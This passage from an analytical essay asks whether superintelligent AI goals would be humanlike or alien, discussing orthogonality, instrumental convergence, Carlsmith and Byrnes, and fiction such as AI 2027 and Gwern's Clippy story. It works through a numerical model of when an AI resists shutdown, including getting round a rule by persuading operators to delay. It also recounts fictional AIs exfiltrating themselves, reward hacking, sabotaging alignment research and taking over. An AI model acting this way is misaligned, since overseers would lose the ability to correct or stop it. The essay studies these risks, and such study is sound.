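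Another reply is that charity requires less similarity than it first appears to. *Conceptual schemes* (Lepore, 1998) summarises Davidson as concluding that others can't differ too much from us in what they believe. An AI could agree with us about rocks, arithmetic and the map of Boston, and still want to turn Boston into paperclips. We could easily interpret its behaviour, because each step would make sense as a way to get more paperclips. Davidson's argument therefore rules out a mind that we could recognise as alien in every respect, but allows very strange goals. It also allows alien ways of thinking, since Kasparov could work out the purpose of Deep Blue's moves without thinking as it did.

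The third reply concerns evidence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour to go on, with the one in David Lewis's 1974 reply to Davidson, who knows all the physical facts about the person. Lewis's interpreter was only a thought experiment, since nobody has such knowledge of a human brain. AI researchers are much closer to having it for neural networks, because they can inspect a network's structure and record its activity.

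Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a small program that read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed the activity that stood for a black piece on a certain square to stand for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece there. This gave the researchers good evidence that the network represented the board, and they didn't have to treat the network as a reasonable conversationalist.

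This doesn't refute Davidson, however, because Li and colleagues knew what an Othello board was and looked for one. Chalmers notes that researchers using standard probes train a separate one for each proposition they want to find, so the method won't find a thought that nobody anticipated. He also accepts that an AI might have thoughts that no sentence of ours expresses, and suggests that we may need new notation to capture them even imperfectly. The outlook is better for goals. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat, which has no language to translate, plausibly has a goal, such as getting the room to 70 degrees.

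### The reader's share

Some authors don't want readers to work the mind out. The literary theorist H. Porter Abbott studies fiction of this kind. According to the publisher's summary, his *Real Mysteries* (2013) explores how a story can make a willing reader experience not knowing, rather than just read about it. One of his subjects is the permanent gap, which is something a story never supplies. *Solaris* does this very well. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode argue that Kelvin and readers experience the ocean's otherness as bodily fear rather than as description. They also acknowledge that the frightening comparisons reflect the attitudes of the people watching. Kelvin's vivid dread doesn't help anyone predict the ocean.

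*Cycles of Narrative Necessity* (2013) warns critics against reducing fictional minds to examples of real human cognition, because this misses what is distinctive about verbal art. That is good advice for critics, but a reader who hopes to learn about AI from a novel has to treat its machine as an example of something and ask what it would do next.

We can predict what a mind will do without understanding it. *Writing the Mind* mentions Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's 1853 story, among the characters who resist psychological understanding. Bartleby answers almost every request by saying that he would prefer not to. Readers still disagree about why, but after a few pages they can predict his next reply. Bartleby is also human, so a character who is hard to understand doesn't necessarily have an alien mind.

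How well a reader can follow a strange mind therefore depends on which part of it is strange. A strange goal causes little difficulty if the author states it. If the thinking is strange, the reader can't foresee individual moves but can still tell where they are heading, as with Deep Blue. If the author hides the goal as well, the reader can only look for habits, as with Bartleby, and can't tell how the mind would behave in a new situation. Kelvin never learns why the ocean sent him Harey, though after getting rid of her once he knows to expect her back.

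## Would a superintelligence's goals be humanlike or alien?

A novelist can tell readers what a machine wants, but no real superintelligence exists yet, so researchers have looked for claims about its goals that would hold however it turned out. Two have dominated the discussion. The orthogonality thesis is that being very intelligent doesn't commit a mind to any particular goal. Instrumental convergence, which accounts for Colossus's seeming ambition, is the idea that minds with very different goals would still want some of the same means, such as staying switched on. If both are right, a superintelligence could want something no human has ever wanted and still behave much like HAL.

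### Almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asks readers to imagine every possible mind as a point in one space. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours there because their brains have nearly the same structure, even though they seem about as different as two people can be. An intelligent alien would probably be further away, but because it had evolved, it might still care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not have any of these concerns, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

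Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at finding ways to satisfy it, such as moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

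A superintelligence could probably question its final goal, but it wouldn't necessarily change it. People often object that a truly intelligent machine would see that its goal was stupid. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a careful version of this objection by Müller and Cannon. A superintelligence by definition outdoes humans in nearly every domain, and humans can think about whether their final goals are worth having, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips without ever asking whether it should would lack an ability that people have. This seems right, but the machine has to judge its goal by some standard, and if it cares only about paperclips, it will notice that giving up the goal would lead to fewer of them. It might therefore keep the goal even if it could explain very well why it is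 wrong to make paperclips out of people.

Bostrom's thesis is harder to defend if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He replies that a machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be superb at planning. Müller and Cannon could fairly ask why a mind that outperforms humans at nearly everything would lack that faculty.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis on biological grounds. Animals evolved the ability to learn and reason because it helped them survive, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and on this view the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. But even if every intelligence must have some values, they needn't be human ones, and a language model didn't acquire its intelligence by evolving to survive.

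Some combinations of goals and intelligence are unstable. Bostrom admits that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any goal and level of intelligence can go together in any given environment, from a weak version, on which there is some environment where they can. The paper's counterexamples affect only the strong version. If the weak version is true, we still can't infer that an AI will be kind just because it is very intelligent.

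The orthogonality thesis is not an argument against humanlike machines, however. It is a claim about which goals are possible, and it allows for a lonely superintelligence as well as one that wants to count grains of sand.

Bostrom added that an AI with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This was reasonable in 2012, when many people expected programmers to write the goal by hand. It is much less obvious for language models, since nobody gives them a goal that way.

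### The chess robot

Orthogonality alone would give us very little idea of what a superintelligence might do. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that some of its behaviour is predictable, because sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would share certain "drives", or tendencies they will have unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot built to play chess. If its owner unplugs it, it can't play any more chess, so it will try to stop the owner. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, and Omohundro concludes that it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Barriers don't help much, because a clever enough robot treats them as more problems to solve. If its designers made it feel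 revulsion at the idea of rewriting its own software, for example, it could build a second robot that didn't feel that revulsion.

The word "drive" is a little unfortunate because, as Bostrom points out, it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. Most people fill in their tax returns because it keeps them out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. Similarly, the robot has an interest in staying plugged in because that helps it achieve its goals.

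Bostrom's list of widely useful things includes survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. It also includes keeping the same final goals, which he considers in a sense more fundamental than survival. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to mind being deleted if a better paperclip maker takes over. But it has a reason to stop an engineer from making it want staples instead, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Clarke's HAL, who believes disconnection would be the end of him, thinks about death more as a person would.

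The rule about keeping one's goals has exceptions, and one bears on AM. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an AI in a conflict might benefit from giving itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and letting its opponents see this so that they would be afraid to harm it. So a machine could acquire something like vengefulness for practical reasons, without any human biology. This doesn't justify Ellison's portrayal of AM, though, because by the time his story opens AM has killed nearly everyone it might have wanted to deter.

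### An AI learns that its operators will switch it off

Numbers make the chess robot's reasoning easier to check. Suppose an AI learns that its operators are about to shut it down partway through a task. Finishing the task is worth 100 to it, and being shut down is worth 10, because the partly completed work has some use. It can try to resist, which succeeds with probability *p* and subtracts 15 from the outcome's value whether or not it works.

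If the AI accepts shutdown, it gets 10. If it resists, it can expect

100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − 15

Resisting is worth 90*p* − 5 to the AI, where *p* is its chance of success, and giving in is worth 10. The AI therefore resists when *p* exceeds one sixth. With an even chance of success, resisting is worth 40. With one chance in ten it is worth only 4, so the AI lets the operators shut it down.

None of these numbers represents a fear of death. If the AI dreads shutdown, so that shutdown is worth −50 to it instead of 10, it resists whenever its chance of success is better than one in ten. Fear makes the AI more willing to fight, but it was already prepared to fight without fear, and other changes matter more.

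| What changes | The AI resists when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/6, about 17% |
| It dreads shutdown (−50 instead of 10) | 1/10, or 10% |
| The task matters far more to it (1,000 instead of 100) | 15/990, about 1.5% |
| A failed attempt leaves it much worse off (−80 instead of 10) | 7/12, about 58% |
| Another system will finish the task (shutdown is worth 95) | Never |
| A rule makes resisting cost an extra 75 | Never |
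| The same rule, but the task is worth 1,000 | 1/11, about 9% |

Whether an AI would resist being shut down depends largely on its exact goal. If the goal is for someone to finish a task, the AI can accept shutdown when a colleague is taking over, but it can't if the goal is to finish the task itself. An AI whose only goal is to follow its operators' current instructions has no reason to resist, since the order to shut down is one of those instructions.

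The rule is less reliable than it looks. At the original stakes, an extra penalty of 75 means that no chance of success is high enough for the AI to break the rule. When the task is worth ten times as much, the AI breaks it whenever the chance of success is better than one in eleven. An absolute ban would hold at any stakes, but only for the actions it covers. If it forbids the AI to block the off switch, the AI may instead persuade its operators to wait until it has finished. If the AI loses only 5 by talking to them, this is worth trying whenever the chance of success is better than one in eighteen.

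### What Golem has at stake

Golem claims that a mind without instincts has no stake in survival or power. The AI in the example has no instincts either, but it resists because it has something to finish. Golem also has something to finish, though it may have stayed calm when the Pentagon threatened it because it thought resistance was hopeless or didn't believe the threat. But a lack of instincts is not enough to support a promise not to defend itself whatever the odds. If Golem wanted only that somebody should understand existence, it could leave that to Honest Annie, who is further along, but it talks as though it wants to know for itself.

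An AI could also seek power without having a humanlike goal. Bostrom imagines one that wants only to calculate the digits of pi, a goal about as unworldly as Golem's. In many situations, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited matter and energy, since more computers could calculate more digits, and to remove anyone who might interfere.

Lem's war computers lose interest in winning wars, one after another. This is puzzling if nearly any goal gives a mind a reason to keep that goal, because a machine that wanted to win wars should have made sure it kept wanting to as it improved itself. Lem's machines may never have had that goal, in which case the Pentagon built only the intelligence. Or Bostrom may be wrong about how rational it is to preserve one's goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that he is, because an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting a goal it has.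 A student who no longer wants to be a doctor, for example, isn't irrational to skip medical school. This holds once the goal is gone, but it helps less while the agent is deciding whether to drop it, because a machine considering whether to want staples instead of paperclips still wants paperclips.

This theory explains Golem's secrecy more easily than its curiosity. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the values people associate with wisdom, and warns that a superintelligence need not have any of them. Most agents have a use for information, but only for information that helps them. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it now has less need for. Similarly, a supreme military planner would have good reason to be curious about enemy submarines but little reason to be curious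 about why anything exists.

### How much power would it want?

An AI that resists shutdown for the sake of a task is still a long way from one that takes over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual argument moves between these too easily. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an AI might find power useful and still not pursue it, or pursue some power without wanting enough to push humanity aside for good. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily obliterating their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners. (Countries also have to worry about their rivals' armies, which a superintelligence might not.)

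The scruples Thorstad describes work like the rule that made resisting less worthwhile, so a lot depends on whether training gives an AI any. He is fairly optimistic about this. He grants that simple systems often learn the wrong lesson. One, which its designers rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view, put a bucket on its head. But he thinks language models understand too much about morality to make such mistakes on a large scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that gives everyone several tumours to test cancer cures faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would consider doing this if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused on moral grounds. This isn't strong evidence, because a clever system that cared nothing for people would also know that refusing was the right answer.

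Other philosophers have tried to work out how far instrumental convergence goes when we know nothing about an agent's goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines agents with randomly chosen goals, where every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, and asks which options they would tend to prefer. He finds some truth in the idea that they would seek power. But which of two options offers more power sometimes depends on what the agent wants. Colossus would have more use for an army than a library, for example, but Golem would choose the library. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any purpose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires and finds that they bias agents towards certain choices, including those that leave less to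 chance and those that preserve their current desires.

Developers don't pick goals at random, however, so the more useful evidence is about what training does.

### A tangle of strange drives

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training leads somewhere alien. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reduces a central argument of their book to four steps:

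1. If developers use anything like today's methods, their AIs will end up with a complicated tangle of alien drives, which happened to produce the behaviour that training rewarded.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that humans would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and remake it to suit itself.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and leave almost nothing that humans value.

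Yudkowsky and Soares often support the first step by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it didn't make them want as many descendants as possible. It made them like sex and rich food, which at the time led to children and kept them alive. People later invented condoms and ice cream, which satisfy those desires without serving the same purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to learn similar substitutes for what its developers wanted, and to reveal them once it can invent things of its own. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they warn that it might then kill people without hating them, either as a side effect or as a means to another end.

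Yudkowsky used to defend a claim like the second step by arguing that human value is fragile. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with this. He argues that if small differences in values are so disastrous, nobody should trust any other human with unlimited power, or even their own future self, whose values may have changed slightly after reading a book. Yudkowsky has since said that *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't rely much on the old argument, because today's methods are too crude to bring an AI's values that close to human ones.

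Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives would probably be hard to satisfy, because at least one of its preferences is likely to be open-ended, so it could always do slightly better with a bit more matter and energy. Bostrom shows that even a modest goal can have this effect. An AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking its count and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as it had nothing better to do.

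### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, thinks the first step is plausible but far from certain. Pre-training teaches a model what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful. Understanding these ideas doesn't make the model honest or helpful, but later training can make use of them. Our ancestors had no idea what genes were, so evolution couldn't have made them want to spread their genes.

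Carlsmith calls a motivation "human-like" if it is built from human concepts. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched ours. So an AI trained on human text could have goals that we can put into words, yet lack loneliness, ambition and other motives typical of people.

He also observes that when AIs had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as completing a task or staying harmless. As of November 2025, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of something truly strange. He complains that pessimists treat each bizarre outburst from a chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more outbursts as evidence that it is easier than they feared. A commenter on the essay replies that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic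 and hadn't expected bad cases so early, so neither kind of evidence moves them much. A system that wanted only reward, for example, would behave well for as long as people could control it. That is true, but people who dismiss good behaviour as evidence shouldn't cite bad behaviour to support their view.

Carlsmith's main objection would stand even if the drives were alien. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an AI would do with the world if it controlled it, while Carlsmith wants AIs that would turn down the chance to take control. He considers four factors that decide whether an AI goes rogue, all of which appear in the shutdown example. Ambition is how much the AI wants what power would bring, like the 100 for finishing the task. Satisfaction is how content it is with the best harmless option, which was worth 10. Failure aversion is how much it minds a failed attempt, and inhibition is how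 much it dislikes the rogue action itself, as with the extra 75. A single open-ended drive supplies some ambition, but the other three factors may outweigh it. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume a machine so powerful that it could take over with almost no effort. Then *p* is close to 1, the AI loses almost nothing by trying, and even slight ambition is enough. He doesn't think this holds for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes can help people make later ones safe.

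An inhibition can restrain an AI without being quite human. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", an alien idea that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI may still refuse to lie its way to power, as long as schmonesty also rules out such lies. Carlsmith compares this AI to an image classifier, which can recognise most new pictures of cats despite making some mistakes that no person would. A flawed idea of a cat causes more trouble if a machine has to create the most catlike thing possible. He thinks rejecting dishonest plans is more like recognising a cat than creating one.

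He concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will act in a new situation, which is where its refusal will matter most. He also concedes that customers will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, and that those AIs may look for ways around whatever restrains them. Apollo Research and OpenAI published AIs' private reasoning in their work on scheming, and he found some of it rather creepy, as though it came from a "strange, alien mind". It seems to him extremely dangerous to rely on such minds to refuse power when they are smarter than we are, and he wants people to stop doing so as soon as they can.

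Carlsmith quotes an answer that Yudkowsky and Soares gave online to people who find today's AIs reassuring. Current systems may only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would encounter them constantly because it would be more intelligent and have more options. If so, schmonesty would have many more chances to produce different behavior from honesty. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to make an AI more capable only while it has no real opportunity to go rogue, test it thoroughly at that level, and keep training it on the kind of work it actually does. This plan is sensible, but it would require a lot of patience from companies that are racing one another.

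### Building in sympathy and pride

Carlsmith's safe AI needs a firm dislike of certain actions, and it isn't obvious where that would come from. In people, it seems to come partly from caring what others think of them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes wants to deliberately give AIs a similar concern.

Byrnes is writing about a future AI that learns much as a human brain does, unlike a language model. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, which determines what the AI finds rewarding, much as people's innate drives make food rewarding when they are hungry. He assumes that the first such AI would be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and cheats whenever that benefits it. To change that, he would build in two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering.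 Approval Reward makes them feel good when they think that people they admire think well of them. Byrnes would leave out the nasty counterparts of these drives, pleasure in seeing enemies suffer and a taste for picking fights with them, which are nearly all that motivates AM.

Neither sympathy nor the desire for approval is safe by itself. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, while one that wanted only admiration might alter people's brains until they adored it. Byrnes hopes that the desire for approval can develop into pride, so that the AI values being honest and considerate even when nobody is watching, and that this would restrain its sympathy. Some people already care how they would look to someone they can't brainwash, such as Jesus or a favourite cartoon character.

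The AI might still waste its sympathy on teddy bears, or care as little about people as people care about bacteria. Human decency may also depend on the risk of getting caught, which a superintelligence would hardly face. Byrnes debates this and decides that some virtues could survive such an imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly. He doesn't know how strong to make each drive. He thinks the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction anyway, and says he is looking for plans that are "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

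Byrnes tentatively favours an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would hate being confused, and because it also cared about people's opinion of it, it would come to take pride in working things out and explaining them honestly. Golem is very nearly this AI without the social feelings, and it regards their absence as a strength. Byrnes would build them in because an AI without them might solve every problem it was curious about and have no reason to tell us the answers.

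## Which stories work out an AI's goals from how it was built?

Byrnes starts with how a future AI would learn and asks what it would come to want. A few fiction writers work in the same order, deciding how people built the machine, then deriving its goal from that and its actions from the goal. The resulting AIs are often charming talkers with very odd aims, so they fit with neither lonely Mike nor the silent ocean of *Solaris*. These stories do better than most on the test of origin. But a goal can follow from a machine's construction and still be unlikely, as *AI 2027* readily admits about the goal it gives its AI.

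### A goal that somebody typed in

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), written under the pen name Iceman, is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro wants an online game for the cartoon's unexpected fans and hires a studio run by Hanna, a leading AI expert. Hanna builds an AI to play Princess Celestia, the ruler of the ponies, and gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. Fans call the AI CelestAI.

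People in the ordinary world fall ill, lose their friends and spend most of the day away from ponies. CelestAI could do far more for them if their minds ran on her own computers, where she controls everything that happens. So she offers to upload them by scanning their brains and continuing their lives inside the game. She needs their consent, but nothing in her goal stops her from making it hard to refuse. According to TV Tropes, she understands psychology well enough, and gains enough influence over the outside world, to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. By the end of the story she is dismantling distant planets that send out complicated radio signals, because whatever lives there isn't human and so has no values she needs to satisfy.

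The story does extremely well on prediction because a reader could work out most of this from a one-sentence goal. Iceman also avoids the blind, literal machine that Yudkowsky and Soares complain about. CelestAI understands that Hasbro wanted to sell a game. She is warm, patient and funny because people like that, and she would presumably be just as willing to be stern with someone who needed it.

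Some fans apparently had to be told that the story was cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. Their mistake is understandable. According to a post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for another science fiction series, most of humanity survives with its values satisfied, which makes them extremely lucky compared with everyone else who experiments with building gods.

They are lucky because Hanna can write down a goal that refers to human values and get a machine with exactly that goal. This is the weakest part of the story, so CelestAI does badly on transfer for the same reason as Colossus.

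### An AI that reads about Clippy

In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment without typing in a goal for his program, HQU. The program begins as random code, and an evolutionary search keeps whichever versions earn the most reward. HQU plays thousands of games, predicts text, browses websites and writes software. It learns that the usual way to solve a problem is to take control of the surroundings.

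At about three in the morning, HQU forms the idea of itself as an agent in a world. It realises that its reward comes from software much like the software it already knows how to manipulate. Then it reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people and make paperclips. (Censors had removed politically sensitive terms from the training data, but not "paperclip".) Clippy's situation matches HQU's so well that HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy.

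HQU imagines what Clippy would do next and sees that it would earn an enormous reward. Clippy would seize the computers that calculate its reward, turn the reward up, and take over the world so nobody could interfere. HQU knows people would call this cheating but doesn't care. It begins to favour actions Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and counts this as more evidence that it is Clippy. Soon it breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out. Within weeks it has stolen a fortune in cryptocurrency, taken over a billion devices and released self-copying nanomachines that turn people into "gray goo".

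HQU's growing belief that it is Clippy is the strangest step, and the reasoning is poor. HQU acts a little like Clippy because it has been thinking about Clippy, and it would do so whether or not it was Clippy, so its behaviour is hardly evidence. But the plot would work without this belief. Although HQU gets the idea from the web page, its motive is the reward, and seizing the computers would bring the same reward to an AI that had never heard of Clippy.

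A more serious doubt is whether HQU would want reward at all. Training might instead have left it wanting something that usually went along with reward. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) gives arguments on both sides. A system that cares about anything besides reward will sometimes score worse than one obsessed with reward, and training will then push it towards that obsession. On the other hand, training stops after a finite number of steps, so it may end before the obsession develops. The same argument also seems to fail for people, since hardly anyone, except perhaps heroin addicts, is obsessed with their own reinforcement.

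If HQU wants reward, its behaviour is easy to predict. It will do whatever makes its computers safer, however small the threat. HQU also transfers better to real models than CelestAI does, since they learn from text about AI and are then rewarded for completing tasks. Iceman took this idea further in the LessWrong comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. He solemnly announced, apparently to any future AI that might read the comment, that CelestAI was far more probable than Clippy because the internet contains more about ponies than about paperclips. He also linked to transcripts of the cartoon for AIs that couldn't yet process video.

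Clippy, as the narrator now calls HQU, can act friendly when it needs to. To get past sales staff and rent more computers, it fakes a face for video calls and jokes with them about whether they still have to use doors as tables. Later the narrator assures us that Clippy isn't conscious and only fake-plans, fake-learns and fake-thinks, then adds, "The deaths, however, are real." Branwen is mocking people who think an AI without human experience can't really plan.

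### Drives left over from training

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, is a forecast written as a story. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, each of which helps build the next. Agent-4, the first to plot against the company, is better than any human at AI research. *AI 2027* traces Agent-4's goals back through the training of its predecessor, Agent-3.

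In early training, Agent-3 settles into the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, much as the persona selection model would suggest. But OpenBrain then trains it to complete long, difficult tasks. Outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, the scoring process can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Agent-3 therefore learns a looser idea of honesty, in which a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as a lie.

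Some of Agent-3's means also become ends. At first it gathers information and resources because they help it to be a good assistant. Working this out every time takes effort, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. Agent-3 then wants information and resources for their own sake, whereas Golem's curiosity has no such history.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and trains in huge simulated companies staffed by other copies of itself. This gives it drives to write code that works, find problems quickly and use computing power efficiently, and less obvious drives to gain knowledge and power. No single copy minds being shut down, since that happens routinely during its work, but the copies as a group try to survive and expand for the same reasons that human organisations do. Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. Kokotajlo and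 his colleagues apologise for anthropomorphism and then compare it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only because he must.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain instead of trying to escape. In Daniel Filan's interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that an escaped AI would have very little computing power and might get caught, while one that stays can expect OpenBrain, and then the government, to hand it more and more decisions. OpenBrain lets Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 secretly builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and deliberately does bad work on any research that might expose it.

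In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain finds evidence, but not proof, that its AI Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some of this research, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. In the ending that *AI 2027* presents as more plausible, a committee hears the evidence and decides to carry on because a Chinese company is only two months behind. In 2030 of that ending, the AIs kill almost everybody with an engineered disease.

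Agent-4's goals are probably the best explained of any AI's in this fiction, and the stages of its training are close to those that real developers use. Its drives also explain why it would stay, hide and try to control its successor. Its behavior is harder to predict at the moment of greatest danger, because the same drives apparently allow for two different outcomes. In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, explores what might happen if it refused to go "without a fight".

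### Why the training doesn't settle the goal

Kokotajlo describes an experiment that shows the main weakness in Agent-4's history. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they later put it elsewhere, the network moved past the cheese toward the corner.

During training, an AI that wanted cheese would have behaved just as well as one that wanted to reach the corner, or one that wanted cheese in the top right corner and hated it everywhere else. Knowing how people trained a system narrows down what it might want, but several goals may remain, and which one the system learns depends on which is easiest for its network to learn. Researchers can't yet predict this reliably, so a novelist who has carefully worked out the training still has to choose among the remaining goals.

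Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to feature prominently in Agent-3. An AI can have more than one kind, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
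| Getting reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward, including knowledge and power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Although these three men wrote the scenario together, Kokotajlo thinks reward, the motive that drives Clippy, is ten times as likely to matter as Larsen thinks it is. Larsen is nearly certain that something outside the main categories will be important, such as a moral theory the AI reasons its way to or a role it picked up from science fiction. All three think an AI will probably pursue different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a man who thinks only about his career until he sees a child drowning in a pond.

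For the story, they made themselves settle on one outcome, and decided that Agent-4 would want things like knowledge and power for their own sake. Lifland recalls that they gave this outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic runs overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in numbers that people can't read. Training rewarded it for solving problems and left it with the kind of tangled, alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from today's methods. It realises that Galvanic could train those drives away, so it acts to protect them. It later gets copies of itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a cancer-causing virus that makes humanity depend on it for treatments.

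Readers never learn in detail what Sable ultimately wants. This makes the story more believable than if Sable had wanted, say, paperclips, because Yudkowsky and Soares make fewer specific claims. It also makes Sable's behaviour hard to predict, except for actions that would serve almost any goal, such as hiding and gathering resources. The story's weakest assumption is that Sable has no scruple strong enough to stop it. Almost any mix of drives would produce the same plot, unless it included the firm dislike of seizing power that Carlsmith hopes to train into AIs.

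### Ten likely steps

People who write these stories usually believe the theory behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares invented Sable to illustrate their argument. When Filan asked how the team had decided that the AIs in *AI 2027* would turn out badly, Lifland said it was probably just what most of them had thought when they began. A coherent plot therefore shouldn't count as evidence for the theory, because an author who believed that training nearly always works could write an equally coherent story in which Agent-4 was kind.

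Detail causes another problem, because each addition makes the whole story less probable, although it usually makes the story feel more real. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Even at 90% a step, it is only about 35%. Lifland says the team wanted the story to feel real because a scenario seems more pressing than an abstract argument. He thinks Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, was probably a large part of the success.

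Branwen links many of his story's events to technical papers. One LessWrong reader was impressed that the links seemed to show every step was feasible. Another, who had read many of the papers, went over the opening several times and still couldn't work out how HQU was put together. A third complained that a link about MuZero, a game-playing program, didn't support the sentence it was attached to, but the second reader disagreed. Few readers will check even one link this carefully, so probably more people find the links persuasive than learn from them.

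However, the 11% is only the chance that events go exactly as the story has them, and the other 89% includes many futures that are just as bad. If Agent-4's successors couldn't make a disease, they could presumably find another weapon. Human extinction in *AI 2027* could therefore happen without the disease, but probably not if the AIs cared about people.

A forecaster can also go wrong by choosing the most likely event every time. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The safest guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but over two years it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once. A story made only of safe guesses would be far too dull to be realistic. Lifland now thinks *AI 2027* probably needed more surprises, though he knows critics would have attacked each one.

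The best defence of such scenarios is that writing out the steps exposes assumptions. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues had said only that a very clever AI would somehow find a way to win, nobody could have disputed a particular step. They also learned from failing to write a happy ending in which people stopped for long enough to solve a really hard alignment problem (giving AIs the goals their makers intend). They couldn't think of believable politics that would allow it. In the happy ending they published, a few months are enough to solve alignment.

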